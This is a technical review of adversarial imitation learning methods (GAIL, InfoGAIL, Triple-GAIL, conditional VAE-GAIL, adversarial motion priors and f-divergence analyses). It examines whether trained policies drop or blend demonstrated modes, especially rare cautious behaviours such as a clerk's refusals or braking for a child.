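The Jensen-Shannon divergence is not itself a reason to drop refusals, since only an exact copy of the clerk brings it to zero. Ho and Ermon proved a corresponding result for the problem from which they derived GAIL. If the cost function inferred from the demonstrator is unrestricted, the resulting policy matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure everywhere. GX-Chen and colleagues showed in a small simulation that the direction of KL doesn't matter when an exact copy is possible. A model that could take any shape recovered both peaks of a two-peaked distribution under both forward and reverse KL.

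A policy with a single adjustable number can represent the clerk without warnings, so limited capacity is no obstacle here. With unlimited records, equal episode lengths, complete optimization and no bonus for randomness (λ = 0), GAIL's imitator would decline 2 percent of requests, and the discriminator could do no better than chance. A positive λ raises the best imitator's refusal rate slightly, to about 2.2 percent at λ = 0.01.

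## InfoGAIL: drivers who pass on the left or on the right

The clerk in the worked case was one person with fixed habits, but recorded human behavior often comes from several people and varies with skill, habit and mood, which a camera doesn't record. InfoGAIL, the extension of GAIL that Li and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives the policy a latent code to account for this variation. Its driving experiments are a good test of the definitions given earlier, because plain GAIL failed in them without quite dropping a mode.

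### A mixture of drivers

Li and colleagues treat the demonstrator as a mixture of policies. In their model, each recorded drive has a code c, drawn from a distribution p(c), that selects one policy for the whole drive. The records include the states and actions but not the code. With two codes, one could stand for drivers who pass on the left and the other for drivers who pass on the right. The imitator is a single network, π(a | s, c), that receives the code as an input. The training program draws a code at the start of each of the imitator's drives and keeps it fixed until the end.

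Adding this input to GAIL is not enough, because the discriminator never receives the code. It scores state-action pairs, and GAIL's objective compares the demonstrator's pairs with the imitator's pairs pooled over all codes. Two policies that visit the same pairs equally often therefore get the same score, even if the code determines the passing side in only one of them.

Pooling also means that an imitator can match the frequency of every state-action pair and still produce drives that no person made. Suppose half of the drivers pass on the left and half on the right. Exactly one policy that acts on the current state alone has the same occupancy measure as the pooled drivers. In each state, it chooses each action as often as the drivers who reach that state do, taken together. Because it does not remember how it reached a state, it can follow one group's route to a point where the two groups'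 routes cross and then continue on the other group's route.

### Rewarding a recognizable code

InfoGAIL therefore adds a bonus for mutual information between the code and the behavior. Mutual information measures how much a state-action pair reduces uncertainty about the code:

I(c; s,a) = H(c) − H(c | s,a)

H(c) is the entropy of the code before anyone sees the pair, and H(c | s,a) is the average entropy that remains afterward. The difference is zero if the policy ignores its code and reaches its maximum, H(c), if every pair reveals the code.

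An exact calculation needs the posterior P(c | s,a), the true probability of each code given a pair, which is hard to obtain. Li and colleagues borrowed a solution from *InfoGAN* (2016), which added latent codes to GANs. A second classifier, Q(c | s,a), estimates the posterior, and training maximizes

L = H(c) + E[log Q(c | s,a)]

The average E is over codes drawn from p(c) and the pairs that the imitator produces under them. The mutual information equals L plus the average KL divergence between the true posterior and Q. This divergence is never negative, so L is a lower bound. The bound is exact when Q equals the posterior. Because p(c) is fixed, H(c) is constant and only the log Q term affects training.

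With two equally likely codes, H(c) is ln 2, or 0.69. If the policy ignores its code, Q can do no better than assign each code a probability of 0.5, and L is zero. If Q gives the right code a probability of 0.95 on every pair, L is 0.64. But a car that follows another may look the same under both codes until it pulls out. If that takes up half the drive, L drops to 0.32. The policy can raise L by revealing its code sooner, perhaps by drifting left before a left pass. If human drivers don't drift, the discriminator can detect this, so drifting can raise the bonus but lower the discriminator's reward. The weight λ₁ on the bonus sets the balance between the two.

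The bonus does not depend on the demonstrations. Q trains only on the imitator's pairs, so any visible difference between codes can earn the bonus. An imitator of the payments clerk could earn it by closing letters with "Kind regards" under one code and "Yours sincerely" under the other, without ever declining a request. Only the discriminator ties the codes to what the demonstrator does, and it pushes the imitator only weakly toward a rare act. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related weakness: the signal that separates the modes comes from the policy's own behavior, so it degrades if the policy fails to produce one of them.

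### The training loop and the Wasserstein score

InfoGAIL trains three main networks: the policy, the discriminator and Q. To save time, Li and colleagues started from a policy trained by behavioral cloning. In each round, the program draws codes, runs the policy with them and stores the drives in a replay buffer. The discriminator then trains as in GAIL, on state-action pairs from the buffer and from the demonstrations, while Q learns to predict which code produced each of the policy's pairs. The policy update adds λ₁ log Q(c | s,a) to the discriminator's reward.

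The full version of the method also replaces the discriminator's probability with a score, f(s,a), as in Wasserstein GANs. Training raises the average score on the demonstrator's state-action pairs and lowers it on the imitator's, and the policy receives f as its reward. If f can change only gradually between similar pairs, the largest possible gap between the two averages is proportional to the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times how far it moves. To keep f from changing too fast, the program clips every weight in the network to between −0.01 and 0.01. Li and colleagues chose this objective because it suffers less from vanishing gradients and mode collapse, an advantage they considered especially important for demonstrations with many modes.

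It would do little to help an imitator reproduce the clerk's refusals. Let d be the distance between handling and declining. An imitator that never declines is at an earth mover's distance of 0.02d from the clerk, so the penalty for dropping a rare act is again small. As long as the imitator declines less often than the clerk, the best f scores declining above handling by a fixed amount, however rare the imitator's refusals become. The gradient toward declining then shrinks in proportion to the imitator's refusal rate, slightly faster than with −log(1 − D).

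### Turning and passing

In the circle experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues used three codes for three circles, and only InfoGAIL's codes came to match the circles. Their main experiments used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and people provided the demonstrations by driving by hand. The policy received camera images, its last two actions, and the car's velocity and damage. It controlled steering, acceleration and braking.

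In the "turn" task, the drivers took a bend in the inside or outside lane. In the "pass" task, they overtook another car on the left or right. Each task had 80 recorded drives of 100 frames each and a code c with two possible values and a uniform distribution p(c).

Early in training, the policy often collided and the two codes produced similar drives. By the end, each code produced its own kind of drive with few exceptions. In "turn," a code halfway between the two values produced a path between the inside and outside lanes, which no driver had demonstrated. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the method generalizes to some extent. The same blend would be dangerous in "pass," where the path between left and right leads into the other car.

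Q was applied to the recorded drives to test whether the codes corresponded to the human modes. On "pass," it assigned 81.9 percent of the state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 50 percent for chance and 55.4 percent for k-means, a standard clustering method. A convolutional network trained on correct labels for 70 percent of the drives reached 90.8 percent on the rest. On "turn," Q classified almost every pair correctly. Q had trained only on the imitator's behavior, so it could do this well on human drives only if the imitator's two ways of passing resembled the human ones. Its accuracy is therefore good evidence that the codes correspond to the human modes. The accuracy does not measure how often the imitator produces each mode, which depends mostly on how often the user selects each code.

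Li and colleagues also added a constant reward for every time step to encourage the car to "stay alive." As in the clerk's case, this would have discouraged the car from imitating any demonstrated behavior that ended a drive early, but neither task included such behavior.

### What GAIL did without the bonus

When Li and colleagues trained a policy on "pass" with the original GAIL objective, the car overtook on the right and then swung suddenly left, toward the path of the drivers who had passed on the left. The policy had combined the two modes over time, so the drive as a whole resembled no demonstration, although most moments in it resembled one. Judged by the side on which the car overtook, the policy would seem to have dropped the left pass, while a count of frames might make it seem to have kept both modes, because the car spent time in the positions of both groups.

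They attribute this to the discriminator, which scores each state-action pair separately, without testing whether the whole drive follows one driver. If the swing takes 5 frames out of 100, the other 95 can still look human.

The form of the policy may also have contributed. An early version of the paper describes policies whose actions follow a bell curve of fixed width. Like the racing policy described earlier, such a policy can't favor both firm left and firm right steering in the same situation unless it uses a code. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the cause was the discriminator's limited information or the limited range of behaviors the policy could represent.

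The paper also compares the average distance that each policy and a human driver covered in traffic before a collision or the end of the run. Behavioral cloning reached 702, GAIL 914, the full method 1,227 and the human driver 1,204. These runs used no latent code. The improvement over GAIL came from the replay buffer, the Wasserstein score and an extra reward for driving faster. The policy reached 1,124 without the extra reward, and 1,178 with an ordinary discriminator in place of the Wasserstein score. The distances don't show whether a policy keeps its modes, or whether the Wasserstein score helps it do so.

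Two reviewers of Li and colleagues' paper for the 2017 NIPS conference asked what would happen if the number of codes did not match the number of modes. In every experiment, the number of modes was known in advance. One of the reviewers also objected that passing on the left and passing on the right are not different driving styles. The modes were all prominent, and none was a cautious behavior such as staying behind the other car.

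Cautious driving appeared in the paper only by accident, in a failed run where Li and colleagues had set the reward for avoiding collisions too high. The agent became too "afraid" of the car ahead and turned repeatedly to slow itself down by friction.

### Robots that kept one behavior out of three

Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, developed nearly the same method at the same time, and their experiments show mode dropping more clearly. They wanted a policy whose actions vary widely when nobody specifies the code and become predictable once somebody does. This goal is a difference between two entropies:

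H(π(a | s)) − H(π(a | s, c))

Expanding it gives the same bonus, log Q(c | s,a), plus a term for the policy's overall entropy. They shuffled the demonstrations into separate state-action pairs, so the imitator had no information about which pairs came from the same episode.

The comparison policies, trained with GAIL, received a latent code but no bonus for using it. The tasks involved a simulated two-jointed arm, a two-legged walker and a humanoid robot.

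| Demonstrated behaviors | GAIL with an unrewarded code | With the bonus and one code value per behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching for 2 targets | Reached 1 | Reached both |
| Arm reaching for 4 targets | Reached 2 | Reached all 4 |
| Walker running forward, running backward, jumping | Only jumped | Learned all 3 |
| Humanoid running forward, running backward, balancing | Only balanced | Learned all 3, but ran backward less well |

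Balancing, arguably the most cautious of the humanoid's three behaviors, was the one that survived. Hausman and colleagues did not investigate why. GAIL may have kept it because standing upright is easier to learn than running, in which case the behavior's caution was a coincidence. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that collapse always removes the cautious option.

On the arm with two targets, different codes began to produce different behavior after about 1,000 training iterations. Hausman and colleagues recommend watching Q's loss during training. If the loss is high or rising, Q can't recover the code, and the policy is probably doing the same thing for every code. They suggest giving the bonus more weight or adding noise to the discriminator's inputs, because the noise weakens the discriminator's reward relative to the bonus.

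With a continuous code, which does not require the number of modes in advance, the arm learned to reach both targets when there were two, but only two when there were four. In another test with two codes and a single target, the arm learned two different paths, although the demonstrations reached the target in one consistent way. The bonus had produced this extra variety, which is harmless for an arm in empty space but could be dangerous near people.

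A NIPS reviewer of this paper noted that walking forward and walking backward are easy to tell apart, and that different styles of walking forward would be a more impressive test. Caution is often a difference of style. A driver who leaves a larger gap before pulling out performs the same maneuver as one who leaves a small gap, and most of their state-action pairs will look alike.

### Choosing a mode from the situation

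With these methods, someone or something must choose the code when the policy runs. In one test by Hausman and colleagues, a robot gripper had to grasp a block and then push it to a goal, and a person changed the code by hand after the grasp. Choosing by hand doesn't work for acts such as braking for a child. Burn-InfoGAIL, a variant for simulated traffic, infers the code from an initial stretch of demonstrated driving.

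Fei, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Triple-GAIL*, trained a third network, the selector, to choose the mode as the situation changes. Their method needs demonstrations labeled by mode. The selector predicts the label from the current state and the previous action, the policy chooses an action from the state and the label, and the discriminator judges the state, action and label together. The selector and the policy are both trained to fool the discriminator. Adversarial training alone guarantees only that a weighted mixture of their outputs matches the demonstrator, so an error in one could offset an error in the other. They therefore added two supervised losses that train the selector to predict the correct labels, one on recorded state-action pairs and one on the imitator's. They proved that the combined objective has a single equilibrium, in which the selector and the policy each match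 the demonstrator.

Triple-GAIL was tested on recorded traffic from Interstate 80, with 50 trajectories each of left lane changes, lane keeping and right lane changes. It drove through the road segment without a collision in 80.9 percent of runs, compared with 73.9 percent for GAIL and 6.8 percent for behavioral cloning. The selector chose the correct label 90.7 percent of the time, but 69.6 percent without the supervised loss on recorded pairs.

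Fei and colleagues attribute GAIL's weaker result to mode collapse. Their evidence is that GAIL's paths did not separate by label, which suggests a lack of control but does not establish that any lane change had disappeared. Their equal samples also removed the imbalance found in real traffic, where drivers keep their lane far more often than they change it. They did not compare Triple-GAIL with InfoGAIL, explaining that InfoGAIL needs a person to specify the code.

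Their other experiment, a simplified strategy game, shows how much choosing the wrong mode can lower the win rate. The demonstrations came from two scripted strategies, each written to beat one of two computer opponents. The right strategy won 95 percent of games against the first opponent and 91 percent against the second, while the wrong one won 38 and 54 percent. An imitator that played both strategies perfectly but picked between them at random would therefore win about 67 and 72 percent. Triple-GAIL won 74 and 68 percent, and GAIL won 60 and 52 percent. When the researchers replaced the selector's choices with the true labels, Triple-GAIL won 79 and 76 percent, so some of its losses came from choosing the wrong strategy.

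A selector could also learn the link between the clerk's fraud warnings and refusals, provided that somebody has labeled the refusals in the records.

### Later accounts of the problem

Surveys from 2025 list mode collapse as a weakness of GAIL but define it differently. *Dexterous Manipulation through Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the term for policies that "capture only a narrow range of behaviors," which is mode dropping, and names a Wasserstein version of GAIL as a way to reduce it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use it for policies that average over several strategies, producing blurry behavior that matches no demonstrator. They present InfoGAIL as a solution and suggest that its latent code might distinguish aggressive from cautious driving, but InfoGAIL's experiments did not include those two styles. Neither definition quite fits the car that overtook on the right and then swung left.

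In more recent work, Mone and colleagues try to find the modes before imitation can lose them. They first group the recorded trajectories by similarity, without fixing the number of groups in advance, and then learn a separate reward for each group. A mode therefore has its own group even if a policy would have trouble producing it. They report better grouping and better rewards than a successor to InfoGAIL.

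The mutual-information bonus is also used outside adversarial imitation. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) applies it to diffusion policies, which generate actions from noise as diffusion models generate images. Such a policy can learn several modes from demonstrations, but later reinforcement learning often reduces them to whichever gets the most reward. The method leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a second policy that chooses the first one's starting noise based on a latent code. A classifier tries to recover the code from the states that the robot visits. It uses states rather than actions because different joint movements can produce the same hand motion, and the bonus would then reward differences that don't matter. Training begins with the bonus alone, so the robot can find its modes before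 the task reward favors one of them. In the paper's experiments, the method matched or improved the success rate of ordinary fine-tuning and preserved more of the variety.

The approach relies on the original policy having kept its modes, but *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) shows that a policy can lose modes even when it is trained without a discriminator and none of the modes is rare. It tested ordinary diffusion policies, trained by imitation, on seven tasks whose demonstrations were well balanced between modes. In Push-T, a block-pushing task, 97.6 percent of runs used whichever mode had become dominant in training. In a task with four ways to place a shoe, the policy used three of them in 38, 38 and 24 percent of runs, and never used the fourth. In two further tasks on a real humanoid robot, either arm could do the job, but the policy used the same hand in every run of a given task.

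## Walking robots: conditioning the discriminator on a demonstration

InfoGAIL's discriminator does not receive the latent code, so a separate bonus is needed to make the policy use it. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, a 2017 DeepMind paper by Wang and colleagues, gives the code to both the policy and the discriminator. The code is a vector z that describes a whole demonstration, so the trained policy can also copy a new demonstration after seeing it once.

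"Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors" compares adversarial training with variational autoencoders (VAEs), models that learn to compress each example into a short vector and reconstruct the example from it. The paper argues that, as a rough rule, a VAE keeps every demonstrated behavior but yields a brittle policy, whereas adversarial training yields a robust policy that shows too few of the behaviors. A VAE keeps the behaviors because it maximizes a lower bound on the probability of the recorded data, which approximately minimizes forward KL, and forward KL heavily penalizes omissions. Its policy is brittle because, like one trained by behavioral cloning, it never practices in the environment, so its errors compound.

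### From a demonstration to a reward

The VAE consists of three networks. An encoder reads the states of a demonstration, forward and backward, and outputs a bell curve from which the program draws z. A policy predicts each recorded action from the current state and z, and a third network predicts the next state. Training minimizes

−log P(actions | states, z) − log P(next states | states, z) + KL(encoder's curve, standard curve)

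The KL term keeps the codes close together, so a point between two codes tends to produce a movement intermediate between the two demonstrated movements. The adversarial stage then repeats four steps with the trained encoder.

1. Draw a demonstration at random and encode it as z.
2. Run the policy with this z.
3. Reward each of the policy's state-action pairs with −log(1 − D(s,a | z)), up to a cap.
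4. Train the discriminator to tell the policy's pairs from the demonstration's pairs, given z.

The VAE's policy stays frozen during this stage, and a new network learns a correction to its actions.

Each demonstration thus gets its own reward function. In plain GAIL, a walker that always runs forward can get a high reward because running forward is one of the demonstrated behaviors. When the discriminator is given the code for standing still, it compares the same run with a demonstration of standing and gives it almost no reward.

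### The lemma and its condition

Wang and colleagues supported the design with a lemma about a simplified version of the objective. For a given z, let p_z be the demonstrator's distribution and q_z the imitator's. If the encoder gives the true probability of each z for each demonstration, then drawing a demonstration and encoding it is equivalent to drawing z first and then a demonstration that fits it. The objective therefore splits into a separate adversarial game for each z. With the best discriminator, the imitator minimizes

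2 · (average over z of JS(p_z, q_z)) − log 4

Instead of this average, plain GAIL uses a single divergence between the pooled distributions. Conditioning on z helps if each p_z has only one mode, because the imitator then has no second mode to drop. Wang and colleagues therefore state the benefit on the condition that z "removes most of the ambiguity." If z carries no information about the mode, every p_z equals the pooled distribution and the objective is the same as plain GAIL's.

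The example of the clerk who declines 2 percent of requests shows how much this condition matters. For an imitator that never declines, the average divergence is 0.0070 if z is uninformative, as in the earlier case without a fraud warning. It is 0.014 if z reveals exactly which requests the clerk declined, as in the case with a warning. If z only narrows the refusals down to a fifth of all requests, of which the clerk declined one in ten, the average is 0.0072, barely more than with an uninformative z.

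An informative z has a more important benefit during training. Declining is the only act demonstrated under the code for a refusal, so the imitator can learn to decline as its usual behavior for that code. The codes come from the records, so the imitator's behavior doesn't affect how often they appear. The chance that a batch of 64 requests includes no refusal code stays at 27 percent even if the imitator has stopped declining.

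It is less certain that the encoder would separate refusals from approvals. It receives only states, a choice questioned by a NIPS reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper, so it can detect a refusal only if the clerk's screen looks different before or after it. The KL term also penalizes storing information in z. For a single choice whose frequency the policy can already represent, this penalty is at least as large as the gain in prediction, so encoding the refusal does not improve the VAE's objective.

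### The walker and the humanoid

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated bodies. For a robot arm reaching for different targets, 1,500 demonstrations were enough for the VAE to work without the adversarial stage.

The second body was a two-legged walker that moves in a plane. The demonstrators were 60 trained policies with target speeds of −1, 0, 1 and 3 meters per second, and several had odd styles of movement. Each supplied 20 ten-second episodes, 1,200 in total. The VAE policy could imitate some of the demonstrators but did poorly in general. A GAIL policy with the same architecture blended different behaviors and showed much less diversity, though the evidence for this was a video. To test their own method, Wang and colleagues encoded 660 of the training episodes and compared the average speed of each with that of its imitation. A chart shows that the adversarial stage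 greatly reduced the difference.

The chart pools all target speeds, so it does not show how well standing still survived. Average speed would also be a poor measure of standing still, because a walker that falls over and lies on the ground averages near zero and would seem to imitate a standing demonstrator well. Standing still was also not rare, so even a perfect score at zero would be little evidence about rare cautious acts. According to the paper's appendix, 12 policies had a target speed of zero and another 24 switched between zero and two other speeds, which made zero and −1 the most common targets. The appendix's counts add up to 72 policies instead of 60.

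The third body was a humanoid with 56 controlled joint angles. It learned from 250 ten-second episodes produced by six controllers with different walking styles, such as "drunk" and "old." The VAE policy imitated them reasonably well but fell too often to be useful, and the adversarial stage made it much more stable. The policy could often switch styles when the researchers blended the two codes over 20 time steps, although it had not been trained on such changes. The researchers measured the share of episodes that ended in a fall. This supports the claim about robustness, but a policy that walked in one style under every code could score just as well.

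One of the paper's reviewers called the comparison with GAIL "purely qualitative" and noted that it covered only one task. The reviewer also asked whether a separate GAIL policy for each style or speed would work equally well, since no single policy would then have to cover several modes.

### A later test with scores for each mode

Five years later, Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the comparison quantitatively in *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*. Their own method has no encoder. For each demonstration, it tries a set of codes, keeps the one that brings the policy's actions closest to the recorded ones, and adjusts the policy to reduce the remaining error under that code. Because only the best code is used for the update, the policy can assign left passes to one code and right passes to another instead of averaging them. A second version adds GAIL's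 reward, with an ordinary discriminator that does not receive the code, and relies on the first version's behavior cloning to keep the modes separate.

In six of their tasks, each demonstrator showed between two and six equally likely modes, such as directions or speeds. They matched each code to a mode so as to maximize total reward, then averaged the reward over 100 runs. They did the same for a circle-drawing task from InfoGAIL.

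| Task | Searched codes, cloning only | Searched codes with GAIL | InfoGAIL | Method of Wang and colleagues | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three circles | 992 | 986 | 766 | 912 | 998 |
| Four-legged "ant," 2 directions | 1,165 | 1,101 | 221 | −385 | 1,069 |
| Ant, 6 directions | 1,073 | 1,023 | −15 | −573 | 1,032 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 directions | 222 | 1,533 | 484 | 84 | 1,686 |
| Humanoid, 6 directions | 5,996 | 5,458 | 1,334 | 2,286 | 6,207 |
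| Walker, 6 speeds | 1,915 | 1,699 | 947 | 1,184 | 1,965 |
| Hopper, 6 speeds | 2,222 | 2,015 | 1,217 | 1,066 | 2,230 |

A low score can mean that the policy dropped a mode, that the code could not steer it, or that it moved badly. A robot-arm test separates these explanations a little better. When shown a demonstration of reaching for a target, the cloning version hit the same target every time, the version with GAIL did so 97 percent of the time, and the method of Wang and colleagues did so 18.6 percent of the time. Entropy, which here measures how spread out the reached points were, was 0.85 for the method of Wang and colleagues and 0.27 for InfoGAIL, compared with 2.18 for the demonstrator. This suggests that both policies had lost part of the demonstrated range.

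The results count against the claim that conditioning on a demonstration prevents collapse in practice, but they come from the developers of a rival method. Vahabpour and colleagues tried several weights for the extra terms in InfoGAIL and in their own method, but do not describe a comparable search for the method that conditions on a demonstration. They also reported results from the training iteration with the highest true reward, which a user without access to that reward could not identify.

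The robustness results agreed with those of the earlier paper. When the ant had to change direction mid-run, the cloned policy often toppled over at sharp turns, while the version with GAIL could switch between all six directions. When 20 percent of actions were random, weighting cloning more heavily lowered performance in several tasks.

This study did not include standing still. The walker's speeds were ±0.5, ±1 and ±1.5 meters per second, and the hopper's speeds also excluded zero. A rare mode might also not get its own code. Suppose the program has two codes for the payments clerk, and a refusal differs from a handled request as much as one sign-off differs from the other. Separating the sign-offs, which split 80 to 20, removes about eight times as much squared error as separating the refusals, so the best use of the two codes is to distinguish "Kind regards" from "Yours sincerely" and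 leave refusals without a code of their own.

### Robot imitation in 2025 and 2026

Robotics researchers now often use a variant of GAIL called adversarial motion priors (AMP). Its discriminator scores short stretches of movement, typically two to eight frames, and needs no record of the demonstrator's actions. These scores usually supplement a task reward, such as one for moving at a commanded speed. The 2025 survey by Li, Hutter and Krause compares AMP with feature-based imitation, which rewards the robot at every frame for matching the joint positions and other features of a particular reference clip.

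A discriminator may reward a close match to one example as if it were a match to the whole data set, which leads to collapse. A feature-based reward, by contrast, falls as soon as the robot stops following the chosen clip, so the robot can't switch to an easier clip without losing reward. But this also makes it hard for the robot to depart from the clip when the situation requires it, as an emergency stop would. Some newer methods relax the tracking when it conflicts with the task.

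The survey reports no new experiments and does not rank feature-based methods against adversarial ones. It describes a return to feature-based methods because adversarial training is hard to keep stable, and argues that both approaches depend on a good representation of how motions relate to each other. It also notes that giving the discriminator a label for each class of motion confines mode collapse to within a class. A policy trained with a "walking" label could therefore still walk but lose the more careful ways of walking.

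*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skill labels keep a humanoid robot from losing skills. The robot learned to stand, turn in place, walk and run, with either a separate discriminator for each skill or a single discriminator for all four. Both versions sampled the skills equally often, so rarity could not explain the loss of a skill.

With the shared discriminator, the robot still stood, walked and ran, but it almost stopped turning in place. Commanded to rotate at 0.6 radians per second, it turned at only 0.08 and kept both feet on the ground 97 percent of the time. With separate discriminators, it reached 0.59 and had both feet on the ground 32 percent of the time. The shared discriminator scored standing and turning about equally, so only the task reward favored turning, by about 0.03 per step. A discriminator trained on turning alone raised this margin to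 between 0.10 and 0.12. For walking and running, the task reward alone already penalized standing still by about 0.08.

Here standing still displaced a more active behavior, stepping around on the spot. Among behaviors with similar rewards, the policy collapsed to the one that was easiest to learn. Similarly, the humanoid that Hausman and colleagues trained retained only the balancing behavior.

Other groups have adopted similar designs. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) reports that AMP tends to collapse on data with several behaviors, and gives its discriminator a code that identifies the skill. *FMP* (2026) replaces the discriminator with a generative model that learns from the motion data before policy training, and can condition this model on the task.

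### Who supplies the demonstration

A policy conditioned on z needs a z whenever it runs. *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments* (Heess, Merel and Wang, 2017), DeepMind's summary of the 2017 work, describes a system that encodes a single observed action and bases a new movement on it. Making the walker stand still therefore requires a demonstration of a walker standing still.

For a choice such as waiting at a gap in traffic, a program could draw z at random from the recorded demonstrations, and a good imitator would then wait about as often as the drivers did. But braking for a child should depend on whether a child is in the road, and a random draw has no connection to that. Conditioning can even make braking harder to learn. Plain GAIL pools all drives, so its discriminator can reward braking for a child in any of them. If z identifies each drive exactly, the discriminator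 has no example of braking for a child under the code of an uneventful drive, and the policy would brake under that code only if its network generalized from drives with other codes. Otherwise, someone would have to supply the braking demonstration as the child appeared, and a system that could do that could already recognize when to brake.

Recent robots use an automatic signal instead of the demonstration. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a fixed rule chooses the skill from the commanded speed and rotation, so the robot stands still when the command is zero. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) trains a robot to protect itself by dodging thrown balls, using 90 clips of people dodging in four directions. It has one discriminator per direction and chooses among them using the predicted escape direction. Both methods can select wrongly if the rule or prediction is wrong.

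*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for robots to learn which demonstrations suit a situation. The method finds movements that earned more reward than expected in similar situations and gives more weight to reference clips that resemble them. Across five simulated tasks, this raised AMP's average return by between 8 and 64 percent. Mo, Gu and colleagues note that the method cannot recover useful behaviors missing from the data and works less well when the robot explores too little. Because relevance depends on the task reward, a demonstration of waiting would also lose weight wherever waiting earned less than going ahead, unless the reward included the harm that waiting prevents.

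## Steering around an obstacle: the argument that dropping modes is safer

The methods described so far are meant to preserve every mode in the demonstrations. Ke and colleagues argue that many tasks need only one, and that trying to cover them all can be dangerous. In their main example, a demonstrator passes a tree on the left in half the runs and on the right in the other half. An imitator whose steering angles must follow a single bell curve, like the racing policy described earlier, has to either keep to one side or aim between the two and often hit the tree.

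Since some failure is unavoidable here, Ke and colleagues look for an objective that will "fail elegantly and safely." An imitator that always passes on the left is predictable, because each of its paths resembles one the demonstrator took. Ke and colleagues also doubt that learning every mode, as InfoGAIL tries to do, is practical, because they expect it to converge far too slowly when there are many modes, though they did not test this.

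### How each method penalizes the tree

Ke and colleagues classify imitation methods by the divergence they minimize. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for the demonstrator and the imitator, so they cancel in the ratio that KL uses. Forward KL between the two distributions of runs is then

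Σ over steps of E[log π\*(a | s) − log π(a | s)]

Here π\* is the demonstrator's policy, π is the imitator's, and the average E is over the demonstrator's runs. The first term does not depend on π. Minimizing the rest means making the recorded actions as probable as possible, which is behavioral cloning with the logarithmic loss.

GAIL belongs to a wider family, the f-divergences, which all have the form

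D(p,q) = Σ q · f(p/q)

for some convex function f. Writing u for p/q, f(u) = u log u gives forward KL and f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL. A discriminator can estimate any member of the family from samples. With the function for Jensen-Shannon divergence, the resulting training objective is GAIL's without its entropy term. DAgger fits the scheme more loosely, since its loss only sets an upper bound on another member, total variation, which is half the sum of |p − q|.

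When experts steer around a tree on both sides, forward KL rules out an imitator that always passes on the same side. Reverse KL penalizes hitting the tree far more than always passing on one side, so Ke and colleagues recommend it.

Reverse KL is harder to minimize because it averages over the states that the imitator visits, which the recorded demonstrations may not cover. One of their algorithms queries the demonstrator for actions in those states. Its performance guarantee assumes that the demonstrator takes every action with probability at least c in every state, and the error bound grows with 1/c. A demonstrator who never steers into the tree has c = 0, so the guarantee doesn't cover the example that motivates the method.

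### A bandit and a grid

Ke and colleagues first tested their argument on problems small enough to solve exactly. One was a bandit, a task with a single state, in which the demonstrator chooses action a or b with equal probability and never chooses c. The imitator could adopt one of three policies: A, which always chooses a; B, which always chooses b; or M, which chooses a and b with probability ε each and c the rest of the time. Choosing c corresponds to hitting the tree.

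In the main test, ε was 0.28, which means that M made the undemonstrated choice 44 percent of the time. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence both selected M, while reverse KL selected A. The exact divergences show how close the decision was for Jensen-Shannon:

| Policy | Chooses c | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always a | 0% | infinite | 0.216 | 0.693 |
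| M with ε = 0.28 | 44% | 0.580 | 0.184 | infinite |
| M with ε = 0.25 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.216 | infinite |
| M with ε = 0.20 | 60% | 0.916 | 0.274 | infinite |

Minimizing Jensen-Shannon divergence, as GAIL does, selects the policy that covers both modes when ε is above 0.25 and the policy that keeps one mode when ε is below it. The main test used a value just above 0.25. At 0.24, GAIL's divergence would have favored the one-mode policy, which Ke and colleagues consider safe. They plotted the effect of ε themselves and placed Jensen-Shannon between the two directions of KL. Their name for ε, "control noise," is a little misleading because a higher value brings M closer to the demonstrator.

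The other problem was a three-by-three grid with an undesirable center. The demonstrator went around the center by more than one route, and random errors affected the agent's controls (0.14) and its movements (0.15). Ke and colleagues enumerated all the available policies and calculated how often each would visit every state-action pair. Minimizing reverse KL gave the policy "Right," which follows one of the routes. Minimizing forward KL or Jensen-Shannon gave "Up," which interpolates between them.

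These calculations involve no training. Ke and colleagues also trained policies on both problems by gradient descent against a discriminator, and again only the reverse-KL version settled on a single mode. They found that sample estimates of the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences were often well below the true values. One possible reason is that an estimate averaged over the imitator's own behavior leaves out any act the imitator never tries, so it can miss even an infinite penalty.

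Ke and colleagues' larger experiments do not test the argument. They compared reverse KL with GAIL on six simulated robot tasks, but the demonstrations came from reinforcement-learning policies with only one mode, so neither method had a second mode to drop or average. Both methods also tended to get stuck, so the researchers mixed in the true task reward with a weight of 20 percent. Reverse KL scored higher than GAIL on three tasks and similarly on the other three, which is evidence about optimization.

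### Does GAIL seek modes or cover them?

The bandit helps to explain why Wang and colleagues regard Jensen-Shannon divergence as mode-seeking, while Ke and colleagues call it mode-covering in their introduction. Ke and colleagues later write that it can behave either way, depending on the task, the demonstrations and the starting point. That fits their bandit better than the introduction does, because a small change in the available policies reverses the outcome.

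Trained GAIL policies show the same variety. The robot arm that Hausman and colleagues trained dropped the mode for one target, whereas the car in the InfoGAIL experiments followed one mode and then another in the same run. Ke and colleagues cite that car as an example of interpolation, but their theory allows for this kind of switching. They prove that the divergence between whole runs is at least as large as the divergence between state-action pairs, so an imitator can match the pairs closely and still produce runs unlike any demonstration.

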